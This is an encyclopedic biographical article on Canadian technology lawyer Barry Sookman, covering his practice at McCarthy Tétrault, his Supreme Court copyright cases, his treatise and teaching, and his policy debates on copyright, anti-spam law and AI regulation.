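# Barry Sookman, Canadian technology lawyer and commentator on AI law

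## Sookman's legal practice at McCarthy Tétrault

Barry Sookman is a Toronto lawyer who works on computer, internet, copyright and privacy law. He is senior counsel at McCarthy Tétrault, one of Canada's large business law firms. He has practised since 1982, and much of his work has been negotiating technology contracts and litigating over copyright. In AI policy, his name comes up mostly in connection with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal government's proposed general AI law. The government introduced AIDA in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law, but Parliament never passed the bill. Sookman criticised AIDA publicly and testified on it in 2023 before INDU, the House of Commons committee on industry and technology. He testified on AI regulation again in June 2026.

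### Career

Sookman studied at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto and joined the Ontario bar in 1982, according to his McCarthy Tétrault biography, *Barry B. Sookman*. His first cases had little to do with computers. Those listed on his website include a condominium corporation's 1983 suit against the developer Cadillac Fairview, with masonry contractors as third parties, and *Consumers Glass v. Foundation Company* (1985), a building owner's claim against its contractor that became a leading Ontario case on limitation periods.

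Technology cases appear gradually in the list. In *Nintendo v. Camerica* (1991), the Federal Court refused Nintendo an interim injunction against sales of the Game Genie, an accessory that let players alter Nintendo's video games. *Delrina v. Triolet* (2002) concerned a programmer who wrote a competing product after working on software for Delrina. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he had not infringed copyright, because much of the similarity between the programs came from their common function.

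Neither the firm's biography of Sookman nor his own gives the date he joined McCarthy Tétrault. The best evidence is a feature from about 2003 in Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine and directory. It traces the foundations of the firm's technology practice to the 1980s and describes Sookman as one of the first "laterals" (lawyers hired from other firms) once the firm began building the group in earnest. It also mentions him alongside George Takach, who led the practice, when discussing the market in 1991. This suggests that Sookman had joined by then, though the article does not explicitly say so.

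By the time of the feature, the group had 40 lawyers. Sookman said of the change in its work, "We started out selling and buying mainframes and now we do outsourcings." In Lexpert's view, the firm's lack of a strong intellectual property practice when the two men started had helped. Several rivals had built their technology groups out of patent and copyright departments, and some of those groups struggled to win the business side of a client's work.

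Sookman went on to head the firm's intellectual property group for six years, then its Internet and Electronic Commerce Group, and later co-chaired its Technology Law Group. The biographies don't date these posts either, but a 2008–2013 directory entry that Sookman reproduces already lists him as co-chair of the technology group and former head of the internet group. An older profile, CAN-TECH Law's *Barry Sookman*, lists him as a senior partner. He has been senior counsel since at least 2024. He has also written a long-running treatise on computer and internet law.

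### Contracts

The less visible half of Sookman's practice is commercial. The *Technology & Internet Lawyer* page on his website lists outsourcing, cloud computing, licensing, joint ventures, AI and military procurement. It describes him as lead technology lawyer in Canada's "biggest and most complicated" outsourcing and cloud deals but names none of them. Such contracts are usually confidential, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check. Chambers, which publishes guides that rank lawyers, describes the firm's technology clients as banks, large technology multinationals, and companies in transportation, aerospace and defence. It names one piece of work, the firm's help to Epic Systems in bidding for Quebec's digital health record contract.

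Suppose a lawyer is working on a bank's purchase of an AI system that screens loan applications. The vendor built the system on another company's model and runs it on a third company's cloud servers. The bank will sign a contract only with the vendor, but a failure at any of the three companies could harm the bank's customers.

Much of the negotiation is about who pays when something goes wrong. The vendor may warrant that the system will perform as described, and may promise to indemnify the bank (cover its losses) if someone sues over copyright or leaked data. The vendor will also want to cap its total liability, often at a multiple of the annual fees, and the bank will press for exceptions, typically for data breaches and intellectual property claims. These clauses can matter more than the price because one serious breach can cost far more than the contract is worth.

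The parties also have to agree on a standard of performance. For an ordinary cloud service, this might be a percentage of time online, with credits against the bill when the service falls short. A standard for AI is harder to draft because a model can be online all month and still give poor answers, and its accuracy can decline as the applicants change. The contract therefore needs an agreed test of quality, a duty to keep testing, and a rule on whether the vendor may change the model without notice. It should also specify whether the vendor may train future models on the bank's data.

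The bank has no contract with the vendor's suppliers, so lawyers use "flow-down" terms, which require the vendor to impose on its suppliers the duties it owes to the bank. If the bank needs to know about a security incident within a day, the vendor's cloud provider must tell the vendor sooner. Large cloud and model providers tend to offer standard terms and resist changing them, so a vendor can end up promising the bank more than it can obtain from its suppliers.

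For banks and insurers, a regulator shapes many of these terms. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises federally regulated financial institutions in Canada, and Sookman says he regularly acts on transactions that must meet two of its guidelines:

- **Guideline B-10** began as a guideline on outsourcing, and Sookman's page still calls it that. The current version, in effect since May 2024, covers third-party risk in general. An institution stays accountable for work it hands to someone else. OSFI expects it to assess a supplier before signing, to watch the supplier's subcontractors, and to plan how it would leave the arrangement. The guideline also lists matters that a contract should address, among them audit rights, data security, business continuity and termination.
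- **Guideline E-23** deals with model risk, the chance of loss from a model that is wrong or that someone misuses. OSFI published a new version in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027 and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and review and monitor them in proportion to that risk. Models bought from vendors count.

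OSFI does not supervise the typical software vendor, so these expectations reach the vendor through its contract with the bank. A bank that must validate a purchased model will ask for documents on how the model works, what its limits are and when it changes. The vendor may regard some of that information as a trade secret. In the loan-screening example, B-10 strengthens the bank's case for audit rights and flow-down terms, and E-23 gives the bank a reason to demand technical information it might not otherwise have insisted on.

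This is the background to Sookman's later claim that uncertainty over AIDA had stalled contract talks. A lawyer cannot easily allocate the cost of complying with a law before anyone knows what it will require.

### Ten cases at the Supreme Court

Barry Sookman's litigation is easier to check because courts publish their judgments. He lists ten cases at the Supreme Court of Canada, nearly all about copyright.

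| Case | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, 2004 SCC 13 | Did a law library infringe copyright by photocopying legal materials for lawyers? | No; the copying was fair dealing |
| *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers*, 2004 SCC 45 | Do internet providers owe royalties for music that others send over their networks? | No, so long as they act only as conduits |
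| *Robertson v. Thomson*, 2006 SCC 43 | Could a newspaper put freelancers' articles in electronic databases without their consent? | Not in the online databases; the CD-ROM editions were lawful |
| *Entertainment Software Association v. SOCAN*, 2012 SCC 34 | Does selling a game by download "communicate" its music to the public, so that a further royalty is due? | No |
| *Alberta (Education) v. Access Copyright*, 2012 SCC 37 | Can teachers' copying of short excerpts for their classes be fair dealing? | The court found the Copyright Board's refusal unreasonable and sent the case back |
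| *Cinar v. Robinson*, 2013 SCC 73 | Did a children's television series copy a substantial part of an artist's unproduced project? | Yes |
| *CBC v. SODRAC*, 2015 SCC 57 | Does a broadcaster need a licence for the incidental copies it makes when preparing programmes? | Yes, but the Copyright Board had to reconsider the fee |
| *Google v. Equustek*, 2017 SCC 34 | Can a Canadian court order a search engine to remove results worldwide? | Yes |
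| *Keatley Surveying v. Teranet*, 2019 SCC 43 | Who owns copyright in survey plans filed at Ontario's land registry? | The Crown |
| *SOCAN v. Entertainment Software Association*, 2022 SCC 30 | Does making a work available online trigger a royalty on top of the one for the stream or download? | No |

Sookman's own list of cases contains some citation errors. It gives both 2004 cases the number 2004 SCC 13, which belongs only to *CCH*. The *Robertson* entry, "[2006] 25 C.R. 363", should be [2006] 2 S.C.R. 363. The list also omits his clients and the outcomes, so it does not show how often his side won.

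Directories name Teranet as Barry Sookman's client in the survey case, and film and music federations as his clients in *Equustek*. He also quotes a comment from the Chambers guides that he acted for Music Canada, the record companies' association, "as an intervener in an infringement case". The description fits *Cinar*, in which Music Canada intervened.

An intervener is a person or group that a court allows to argue in a case without being a party. Interveners usually care about the rule the court will set, since it will bind them later, and the court keeps their role small. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the privacy appeal discussed below, shows the usual limits. The court allowed each of the seven interveners ten pages of written argument and five minutes of oral argument, and barred them from adding evidence, raising new issues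 or taking a position on who should win. Representing an intervener is therefore a much smaller task than running a party's case, but a count of Supreme Court appearances includes both.

*CCH* and *Alberta (Education)* both depended on fair dealing, the exception in Canadian copyright law that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. A court first asks whether the use serves a purpose named in the Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. It then asks whether the use is fair, which depends on factors such as how much the person copied, whether there were alternatives, and how the copying affects the market for the work. In *CCH* the court called fair dealing a right of users and said that judges should not read it narrowly. This changed the balance between publishers and readers and left room for argument about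 uses that nobody had in mind in 2004. Sookman now lists among his services advice on fair dealing and on the use of protected works to train AI models.

### Survey plans and search results

Teranet, Sookman's client in *Keatley*, runs Ontario's electronic land registry and sells copies of the documents in it, including plans of survey, the drawings that fix property boundaries. About 350 land surveyors brought a class action, arguing that they owned the copyright in the plans they had drawn and that Teranet infringed it with every copy it sold.

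The case depended on section 12 of the Copyright Act, which gives the Crown (the state) copyright in any work "prepared or published by or under the direction or control" of the government. The surveyors worked for private clients, so it was hard to say that the province had directed the preparation of the plans. But Ontario's land registration statutes dictate what a plan must contain and how it must look, give the province custody of it, let officials require corrections, and govern how the public gets copies. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for the majority, held that these powers amounted to control over publication and that copyright therefore belonged to the Crown.

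All seven judges agreed that the surveyors should lose, but three of them worried that a broad reading of section 12 could give the government copyright in private works merely because an official body published them. The three would also have asked whether the work serves a public purpose and whether Crown copyright would further that purpose. This difference did not affect the outcome for Teranet. The province owned the copyright and had licensed it to Teranet, so the claim failed.

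Sookman's clients had a smaller part in *Equustek*. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing device. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its results, but only on google.ca. Datalink moved its material to new pages, and buyers elsewhere could still find it. A British Columbia judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

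Google appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017 by seven votes to two. The majority applied the ordinary test for an interim injunction, considering whether there was a serious issue to try, whether the applicant would suffer harm that money could not repair, and which side would suffer more from the court's decision. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order confined to Canada would have achieved little. Google had not shown that compliance would break any foreign law, and it could return to court if that changed. The dissenting judges said that the order was permanent in effect, that Google had done nothing wrong, and that there was little proof the order would work.

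According to a 2017 directory entry that Barry Sookman quotes, he represented two of the interveners: the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies, and its counterpart for film, the International Federation of Film Producers Associations. They had an interest in the case because pirate sites move between countries, as Datalink did, and a film or record company gains little if a search engine hides a site only from Canadians. Later in 2017, after the ruling, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. The British Columbia court still refused to change the order because obeying it did not require Google to break American law.

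### The Facebook privacy case

Sookman has acted for Facebook in its dispute with the federal Privacy Commissioner, the most important privacy case on his list. The dispute arose from an app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which launched in November 2013 and became notorious through the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The app collected data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. CIPPIC (2026), a public interest law clinic that intervened in the appeal, reports that 272 Canadians installed the app, while Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000.

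The Commissioner alleged that Facebook had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's private-sector privacy law, by failing to obtain meaningful consent and failing to safeguard users' data. In 2023 Justice Michael Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the application. According to Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA*, he found an "evidentiary vacuum" on consent and held that the Commissioner had not proved the case. Facebook's formal position was that users had agreed to its Terms of Service, about 4,500 words long, and its Data Policy, about 9,100 words long.

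In September 2024, the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision and found Facebook in breach on both points. Torys' *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision* (2024) stresses the court's test for consent, which is based on what a reasonable user of the service would have understood. This test weakened the objection about missing evidence, because a judge can apply it to the policies without hearing from individual users. CJME reported that the court also held that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform without adequately supervising them, and that the lower court had erred in law by failing to engage with the evidence on this.

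The Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to hear Facebook's appeal. Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* identifies the two issues as what meaningful consent requires and how far an organisation must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information. A strict answer on monitoring would push companies to audit their partners as well as bind them through contracts like those described above.

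Nine judges heard the appeal on March 19, 2026. Sookman was one of five McCarthy Tétrault lawyers for Facebook, though his colleague Michael Feder presented the oral argument. Swift (2026), in *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*, described Facebook's lawyer as often on the defensive during about three hours of argument. The court reserved judgment, and its docket still showed no decision in early September 2026. The appeal probably explains why Sookman now counts 11 Supreme Court appearances on one page of his website, while his biography still gives ten.

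### Rankings

Legal directories have placed Sookman at or near the top of his field for two decades. Best Lawyers has listed him since 2006, and Lexpert puts him in its "Most Frequently Recommended" class. Chambers' 2026 Canadian guide names him a "Senior Statesperson" in both information technology and intellectual property. The 2027 edition ranked AI lawyers for the first time, and Sookman reports the same title there. Such rankings draw heavily on the opinions of clients and other lawyers, so they are fair evidence of his reputation, but not of whether his views on AI regulation are right. Some of the praise also comes from his own firm. Nearly identical profiles at Chambers, Lexpert and the Legal 500 call him "one of Canada's foremost authorities", and Chambers and the Legal 500 both mark the text as McCarthy Tétrault's. Sookman's rankings page also lists two 2024 awards for the Federal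 Court's Facebook ruling, which the Court of Appeal overturned in September of that year.

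## The treatise, the casebooks and the teaching

In 1989, seven years after joining the Ontario bar, Barry Sookman published the first version of his treatise on computer law, a systematic reference work that he has kept revising since. It has grown from one volume to eight, and its title now includes "artificial intelligence". He has also written a dictionary of technology terms, co-written two casebooks and taught intellectual property at Osgoode Hall Law School.

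### From computer law to AI law

Sookman's treatise was first titled *Computer Law: Acquiring and Protecting Information Technology*. As the title suggests, much of a technology lawyer's work at the time was writing contracts for hardware and software, and using copyright, patents and trade secrets to stop others from copying them. In 1999 the publisher, Carswell (now part of Thomson Reuters), renamed it *Computer, Internet and Electronic Commerce Law*. The same year, Sookman wrote in *Electronic Commerce, Internet and the Law*, an article in a New Brunswick law journal, that new means of communication might one day surpass the revolutions brought by the printing press, the telephone and television.

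| Date | Volumes | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 | *Computer Law: Acquiring and Protecting Information Technology* |
| December 2011 | 6 | *Computer, Internet and Electronic Commerce Law* |
| 2016 | 7 | Same |
| About 2020 | 8 | Same |
| November 2023 | 8 | Same |
| June 2026 | 8 | *Computer, Internet, Electronic Commerce and Artificial Intelligence Law* |

The figures for 2011 and 2023 come from the Courthouse Libraries BC record of *Sookman* (1989). The others come from Sookman's own accounts, including a notice about his books (Sookman, 2017) and his page on the treatise. The treatise also ran to five volumes at one stage, according to the bookseller Wildy's entry for *Computer, Internet and Electronic Commerce Law Looseleaf* (1988).

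The title probably changed between November 2023, when the library record still had the old one, and June 2026, when Sookman used the new one in his written evidence to INDU, *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman 2026). The publisher's sales page, Thomson Reuters' *Sookman* (1988), still carries the date of the original book and doesn't give the date of the change. It files the treatise under AI and intellectual property but lists no AI chapters, so the new title doesn't show how much AI material Sookman has added. He had already covered part of the subject in 1989 and 1990, when he published papers on copyright in works created with computers or generated by them.

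The opening chapters still follow the plan of the 1989 title. After an introduction, the first volume covers contracts for hardware, software and related services. The second covers copyright and trade secrets. Other parts deal with software patents, electronic contracts, privacy, domain names, consumer protection, electronic evidence and which country's courts can hear an internet dispute. The appendices reprint statutes and treaties from Canada and abroad.

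This range suits Sookman's practice. A lawyer negotiating the bank's AI purchase described earlier would need the material on contracts, privacy and copyright, and might otherwise have to consult three specialist books.

### How the treatise stays up to date

The print version is a loose-leaf, kept in binders so that the publisher can replace some pages without reprinting the whole work. When the Supreme Court decides an important copyright case, the author has to find every passage that the decision makes wrong or incomplete, rewrite it, and add the case to the notes. The publisher then sends subscribers a "release", a packet of new pages with instructions for filing them.

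The August 2026 instructions for CEB's *Internet Law and Practice in California* (2026), a comparable American work, show how looseleaf updating works. Subscribers had to replace pages 3A-1 to 3A-32, in a chapter on artificial intelligence, with new pages 3A-1 to 3A-38. In another chapter, the publisher added a page numbered 3-72.2, which made room for new text without renumbering later pages. The main news in a release can be a single judgment. lawlibrary.ca's *Looseleaf Updates* introduces a release for a Canadian treatise on judicial review with a summary of a 2025 Supreme Court decision on abuse of process.

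According to the British Columbia library record, the Vancouver set was current to November 2023, but updates to the Victoria set stopped at December 2011. Anyone relying on the Victoria set would miss Parliament's 2012 overhaul of the Copyright Act and the Supreme Court's 2012 copyright judgments, two of which are on Sookman's list of cases.

In November 2026 Thomson Reuters charged $2,098 for the print and electronic versions of the treatise together and $1,212 for the electronic version alone. An annual subscription includes all updates and renews automatically. At these prices the buyers are mainly law firms, corporate legal departments and libraries. The publisher also supplies the treatise as an online database, and Villanova University's law library in Pennsylvania lists *Sookman* in that form.

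The treatise is continuously revised, so once the old pages are gone, it can be hard to find out what it said when a judge relied on it. A careful citation therefore gives the date or release number as well as the page.

### Citations in court

Canadian judges must follow statutes and the decisions of higher courts, but not treatises. They still cite treatises, sometimes because a good one sets out settled law more conveniently than a string of cases. A treatise can matter more when no binding case exists. Its author may have collected foreign decisions or worked out how an old rule should apply to a new technology, and the judge can adopt that reasoning.

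Sookman lists 17 decisions that he says cite his books or quote them approvingly. They date from 1989 to 2017 and include rulings of the Federal Court, the Tax Court and courts in four provinces. The highest court on the list is the Ontario Court of Appeal. Two of the decisions are criminal cases about electronic evidence, and others concern tax, remedies and software copyright.

Two of the decisions concern whether terms bind a person who never signed them, a recurring problem in technology law. In *North American Systemshops v. King* (1989), an Alberta judge held that a software seller could not rely on licence terms packaged with its program, because it had not brought them to the buyer's attention at the time of sale. Sookman's work reached the courts the same year his treatise came out.

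In *Century 21 v. Rogers* (2011), Zoocasa, a property search site owned by Rogers, had copied listings from Century 21's website, whose terms of use prohibited this. Zoocasa had never clicked a button to accept the terms, but the British Columbia Supreme Court held that it had formed a contract by continuing to use the site while knowing about them. The judge drew on American decisions about similar "browsewrap" terms, a kind of comparison that a treatise with international coverage makes easier.

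Sookman's list places both cases under electronic contracting but does not quote the passages the judges used. The list is good evidence that judges found his work useful over nearly three decades, but much weaker evidence that his work changed the result of any case.

The most senior citation came in *Delrina v. Triolet* (2002), a software copyright appeal that Barry Sookman includes among the cases he worked on. He has also published comments on *CCH*, *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers* and *Equustek*, all Supreme Court cases in which he appeared. His *Equustek* comment is titled "U.S. Court Thumbs Its Nose at Supreme Court of Canada". Practitioners write much of the commentary on Canadian law, and arguing a case can help an author understand it better, but readers should know when the commentator had a client in the dispute.

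### The dictionary

The dictionary, *Computer, Internet and Electronic Commerce Terms: Judicial, Legislative and Technical Definitions*, grew out of the treatise's glossary. Sookman (2001) is 324 pages long, according to its library record. Carswell later published the dictionary annually, and Sookman's biography lists editions up to 2022.

The entries come from judgments, statutes and regulations in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Many terms have several definitions because their meaning depends on the law that uses them. Canada's Copyright Act, for example, defines "computer program" as a set of instructions or statements for use in a computer to bring about a specific result. The Criminal Code defines it as computer data that makes a computer system perform a function, and CASL, the anti-spam law, borrows that definition for its rules on installing software.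 A lawyer who relied on the wrong statute's definition could misjudge whether a client's product was covered. The book is also useful to contract drafters, since a term that a court has already interpreted carries less risk than one they invent.

### Two casebooks

A casebook reprints extracts from important judgments with commentary, so that students can see how the courts reasoned. Sookman co-wrote *Copyright: Cases and Commentary on the Canadian and International Law* with Steven Mason, a colleague at McCarthy Tétrault, and Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode. He co-wrote *Intellectual Property Law in Canada: Cases and Commentary* with Mason and Dan Glover, another colleague at the firm. Carswell published second editions of both in 2013.

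The copyright book presents Canadian decisions alongside foreign ones. The intellectual property book covers a wider subject and focuses on Canada, and Sookman emphasises recent Supreme Court decisions in his description of it. Both books were meant for practising lawyers as well as students.

His biographies list no later editions. The 2013 books came out before the Supreme Court's decisions in *Equustek* and *Keatley*, and well before courts began hearing cases about generative AI. The books remain useful for the older law, but students will need a newer source on questions such as whether an AI company may train a model on newspaper articles.

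### Carys Craig on copyright and AI

Craig addressed that question when she testified to the INDU committee on March 23, 2026, about ten weeks before Sookman testified in the same study of AI in Canada's strategic industries. She also directs IP Osgoode, the law school's intellectual property programme.

According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 029* (2026), Craig argued that copyright should not obstruct AI training. She said that training turns expressive works into statistical patterns and that copyright does not protect the information a developer extracts this way, so it is unclear whether training involves the owner's rights at all. Even if it does, she thinks fair dealing, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it, probably permits most of this copying. She wants Parliament to confirm that text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections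 of works) does not infringe copyright.

Craig also opposed compulsory licences for training data. She argued that the richest companies could pay for them while university researchers, non-profits and start-ups could not, so a measure meant to restrain large technology companies might strengthen those companies. In an interview for York University's *AI and copyright law*, she said copyright was likely to become "a tool to advance corporate power". Copyright owners can reply that without licences the same large companies get valuable material for nothing. Craig answers that creators would gain little from licensing and that the harms of AI need laws designed to address them. She also wants the law to keep denying copyright to AI-generated works, and considers this the most effective protection copyright can give human creators.

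Sookman has generally been more protective of copyright owners. In 2009 he and Glover submitted "Why Canada Should Not Adopt Fair Use" to the federal copyright consultations. Fair use, the American exception, has no closed list of purposes, unlike Canada's fair dealing. This matters for AI because a Canadian developer relying on fair dealing must first show that its training serves one of the listed purposes, most plausibly research.

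His 2026 evidence to INDU, however, does not contradict Craig's. Sookman took no position in his written submission on whether training infringes copyright. He mentioned training-data transparency laws as one kind of American state law that AI companies already have to follow, but added that he was not advocating any of these laws specifically. Both witnesses also warned that badly designed rules could drive AI development out of Canada, though Craig was speaking about copyright licences and Sookman about AI-specific regulation.

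Canadian law remains unsettled on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair dealing. Two American courts held in 2025 that such training was fair use, but HillNotes' *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that fair use differs from fair dealing. The federal government's AI strategy of June 2026 did not resolve the question, and McCarthy Tétrault's *AI for All* suggests that the courts may have to.

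### Teaching at Osgoode

Sookman has taught intellectual property as an adjunct professor at Osgoode, where he had studied. No biography gives the years, but he was probably teaching there before 2016. CAN-TECH Law's profile describes him as an adjunct and credits him with a six-volume treatise, and the treatise had seven volumes by 2016.

The end date is harder to establish. McCarthy Tétrault's biography, which includes directory rankings from 2024, says that he "is" an adjunct professor who teaches the subject. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 041* (2026) records him telling the committee in June 2026, "I've also been an adjunct professor". This wording suggests, though not conclusively, that he no longer held the post, and law firms can be slow to update biographies.

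He still has links with the school. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, lists him as an adviser to IP Osgoode, though its profile of him is out of date in other respects. In October 2026 he posted takeaways from a talk he gave on AI and intellectual property for Osgoode's professional development programme, which teaches practising lawyers.

### The annual case reviews

Sookman also gives an annual review of new cases to the Toronto Computer Lawyers' Group. The talks go back to at least 2011, when Sookman posted slides on the previous year's developments, including several privacy disputes. *Developments in Computer, Internet and E-Commerce Law (2012-2013)* summarised cases from Canada, the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Israel. The 2024 review covered more than 75 cases.

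The reviews probably help him maintain the treatise, since both begin with reading the year's decisions and working out what has changed. Lawyers who cannot justify buying the $2,098 treatise can read the review slides free on his website, where his computer and internet law updates now include AI ethics, AI regulation and blockchain.

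## The blog, law-reform work and the route to AI

Sookman publishes most of his commentary on his blog, barrysookman.com. His biography doesn't give a start date for the blog, but it was running by 2011. It earned recognition in the Clawbies, the Canadian law blog awards, in 2012, 2013 and 2022.

In a typical post, Sookman sets out the facts and ruling in a new judgment, then explains what he thinks the judge got wrong or left open. The longer posts have endnotes and read like short law-journal comments. He often writes quickly. His post on *Clare v. Meta*, an AI copyright ruling, appeared the day after the Federal Court released the decision on November 24, 2026. Other posts introduce his slides, speeches and submissions to government.

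Sookman uses some posts to warn other lawyers. In May 2025 he wrote about *Ko v. Li*, in which an Ontario judge reprimanded a Toronto lawyer for citing cases that did not exist. He called AI "a wonderful tool" and thought lawyers might soon be negligent if they did not use it in some ways, but he stressed that it still invents things. He had earlier questioned a Federal Court notice that requires parties to declare AI-generated content in court documents. He saw no convincing reason for a declaration when a person had properly checked the text.

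### What his readers want

The blog's older posts were mainly about copyright, online contracts and Canada's anti-spam law, CASL. In early 2026, Sookman still highlighted his "unofficial FAQ" on CASL, a post on the 2012 copyright reforms and another on cloud contracts. By then most of his new posts were about AI, including one on OSFI's E-23 guideline, which also comes up in his work for banks. Of the 11 posts on the front page at the start of December 2026, nine were about AI.

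At the end of 2025, Sookman listed his 25 most popular posts of the year. Nineteen were mainly about AI, including 12 on copyright or related intellectual property questions. None was about CASL. The most popular post discussed an Alberta ruling on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and the collection of personal data from public websites. The list reflects what people read in 2025, including older posts such as his January 2023 critique of AIDA.

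Sookman says that AI prepared the summaries in the list, "with some tweaks by me for accuracy", so they are a poor guide to his exact views. He also asked a language model to compare the posts' popularity on the blog and on LinkedIn. He gives no visitor numbers, so the size of the audience is unknown, but the ranking is still useful evidence of readers' interests.

### Copyright and digital locks

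Before Sookman turned to AI, his main public opponent was Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who writes a widely read blog. Their longest argument was over copyright reform. Parliament passed the Copyright Modernization Act in 2012, and its most disputed provisions protected "digital locks", such as encryption, that control access to a work. With limited exceptions, the Act made it unlawful to break a lock even for a use that copyright law otherwise permits.

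Geist argued that this took away rights the Act gave. For example, a teacher might have a fair dealing right to copy a film clip but no lawful way to get past the encryption on the disc. He wanted Parliament to forbid breaking digital locks only when the purpose was to infringe copyright, and said that the international treaties Canada planned to join allowed this.

Sookman defended stronger protection for digital locks, arguing that they made new services such as online rentals and subscriptions possible, and that a broad exception would create a market in lock-breaking tools that infringers could use too. This is a reasonable practical objection, but it doesn't help the teacher. Parliament kept the strong rule in 2012, then in 2024 allowed people to break locks to repair products or make them work with other products.

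Sookman spoke about copyright reform again before INDU in December 2018. The committee's report the next year recommended treating the fair dealing purposes in the Act as examples, so that courts could accept others. That would bring Canada closer to American fair use, which he had opposed in 2009. Parliament has not made the change. On both digital locks and fair use, his position matched the interests of the record and film producers he has represented, whose income depends on controlling copies.

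The dispute over digital locks resurfaced in a case between Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa news site, and the federal government. Parks Canada staff had shared a subscription password to read paywalled articles. In 2024 the Federal Court declared that this was fair dealing and that using a valid password did not break a digital lock. Geist welcomed the ruling, while Sookman criticised the court's treatment of both fair dealing and the subscription terms.

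In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal set the declarations aside. Smart & Biggar, an intellectual property law firm, cautions that later courts may still adopt the reasoning behind them. The firm expects the issue to matter for AI training because developers may want paywalled articles.

### The anti-spam law

CASL, which took effect in 2014, bars businesses from sending commercial electronic messages unless the recipient has consented or an exception applies. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) can fine a company up to $10 million for a violation.

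Sookman thought Canada's anti-spam law was far too broad. It bans nearly all commercial messages, with some exceptions, so a small firm can break it with an email that few people would call spam. He argued for changing it in blog posts and before the House of Commons industry committee (INDU) in October 2017.

Geist had served on the federal task force that recommended an anti-spam law in 2005. He defended consent as the basic rule because recipients bear the nuisance of unwanted email, while a business can ask before writing. There was also some evidence that the law worked. Cloudmark, an email security company, reported in 2015 that spam sent from Canada had fallen by about 37% and that Canadians were receiving 29% less email overall. The drop in overall email may have included legitimate messages that businesses no longer dared to send.

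In 2017 the government suspended a CASL provision that would have let individuals sue over violations, and INDU called for clearer rules without recommending repeal. In 2020 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld CASL against a constitutional challenge, finding that its limits on free expression were justified. Barry Sookman lists that challenge, *3510395 Canada v. Canada*, among his cases. He also advises businesses on CRTC investigations and the suspended right to sue. Those clients would have benefited from a narrower law, though complicated laws also create work for lawyers.

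### FairPlay and website blocking

In January 2018 FairPlay Canada, a coalition of media and telecom companies that included Bell, Rogers and the CBC, asked the CRTC to set up a system for blocking pirate websites. A new agency would identify sites "blatantly, overwhelmingly or structurally" engaged in piracy. If the CRTC agreed, it would order every internet provider in Canada to block them. Sookman filed a personal submission in support that March.

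Geist wrote a long series of posts against the plan. His most serious objection was that no judge would have to approve a block before it took effect. He also warned that blocking could catch lawful sites, that the system might expand to other kinds of content, and that small internet providers would struggle with the cost. He argued that copyright owners already had strong remedies in court, and that the coalition had not shown that piracy in Canada was bad enough to justify a new one.

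On his blog, Sookman replied to Geist that many other countries already blocked pirate sites and that parties could challenge the CRTC's decisions in court. He also rejected the claim that blocking would violate net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, because he did not think the principle protected illegal services. But a court challenge would come after the CRTC's order, so a wrongly blocked site could lose its Canadian visitors while it waited for a ruling.

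The CRTC rejected the application in October 2018 because it lacked the power to create the system, and did not rule on whether blocking was a good idea. Copyright owners then went to court, and in 2019 the Federal Court ordered internet providers to block GoldTV, an unauthorised television service. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2021. Sookman lists the appeal, *Teksavvy v. Bell Media*, among his cases. Canada got website blocking, but a judge had to approve it first, which answered Geist's main objection. The FairPlay plan would have benefited the same film and record producers Sookman had argued for in *Equustek*, where the remedy was removal from search results.

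### The first AI submissions

Sookman's biography lists 13 recent submissions and appearances before government bodies, from 2016 to 2023. The earliest were about trade, CASL and privacy. The first on AI was a March 2020 submission to a consultation by the federal Privacy Commissioner, who enforces PIPEDA, the private-sector privacy law.

The Commissioner wanted to change PIPEDA to deal with AI. The proposals included a right to object to automated decisions, a right to an explanation of them, and new ways to use data lawfully when consent was impractical. Sookman had made a submission to the same office the previous August about sending personal data across borders.

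In 2021 the federal government held a consultation on copyright, AI and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with software and a network connection). The government asked whether the Copyright Act needed an exception for text and data mining, who should own works made with AI, and who should be liable when an AI system infringes copyright. Sookman made a submission to the consultation and another that year on the liability of internet intermediaries. His biography lists the subjects of his 2020 and 2021 submissions, which show when he took up AI policy, but doesn't say what he recommended.

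In December 2020, between the two AI consultations, he joined a roundtable with the trade minister, Mary Ng, on how the government's proposed privacy law would affect small businesses. A later version of that proposal became part of Bill C-27.

### Can an AI be an inventor?

Sookman also came to AI through intellectual property. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In 2020 the United States Patent and Trademark Office refused the applications because American patent law requires an inventor to be human. Sookman wrote a blog post about the decision and still listed the post among his highlights in 2026.

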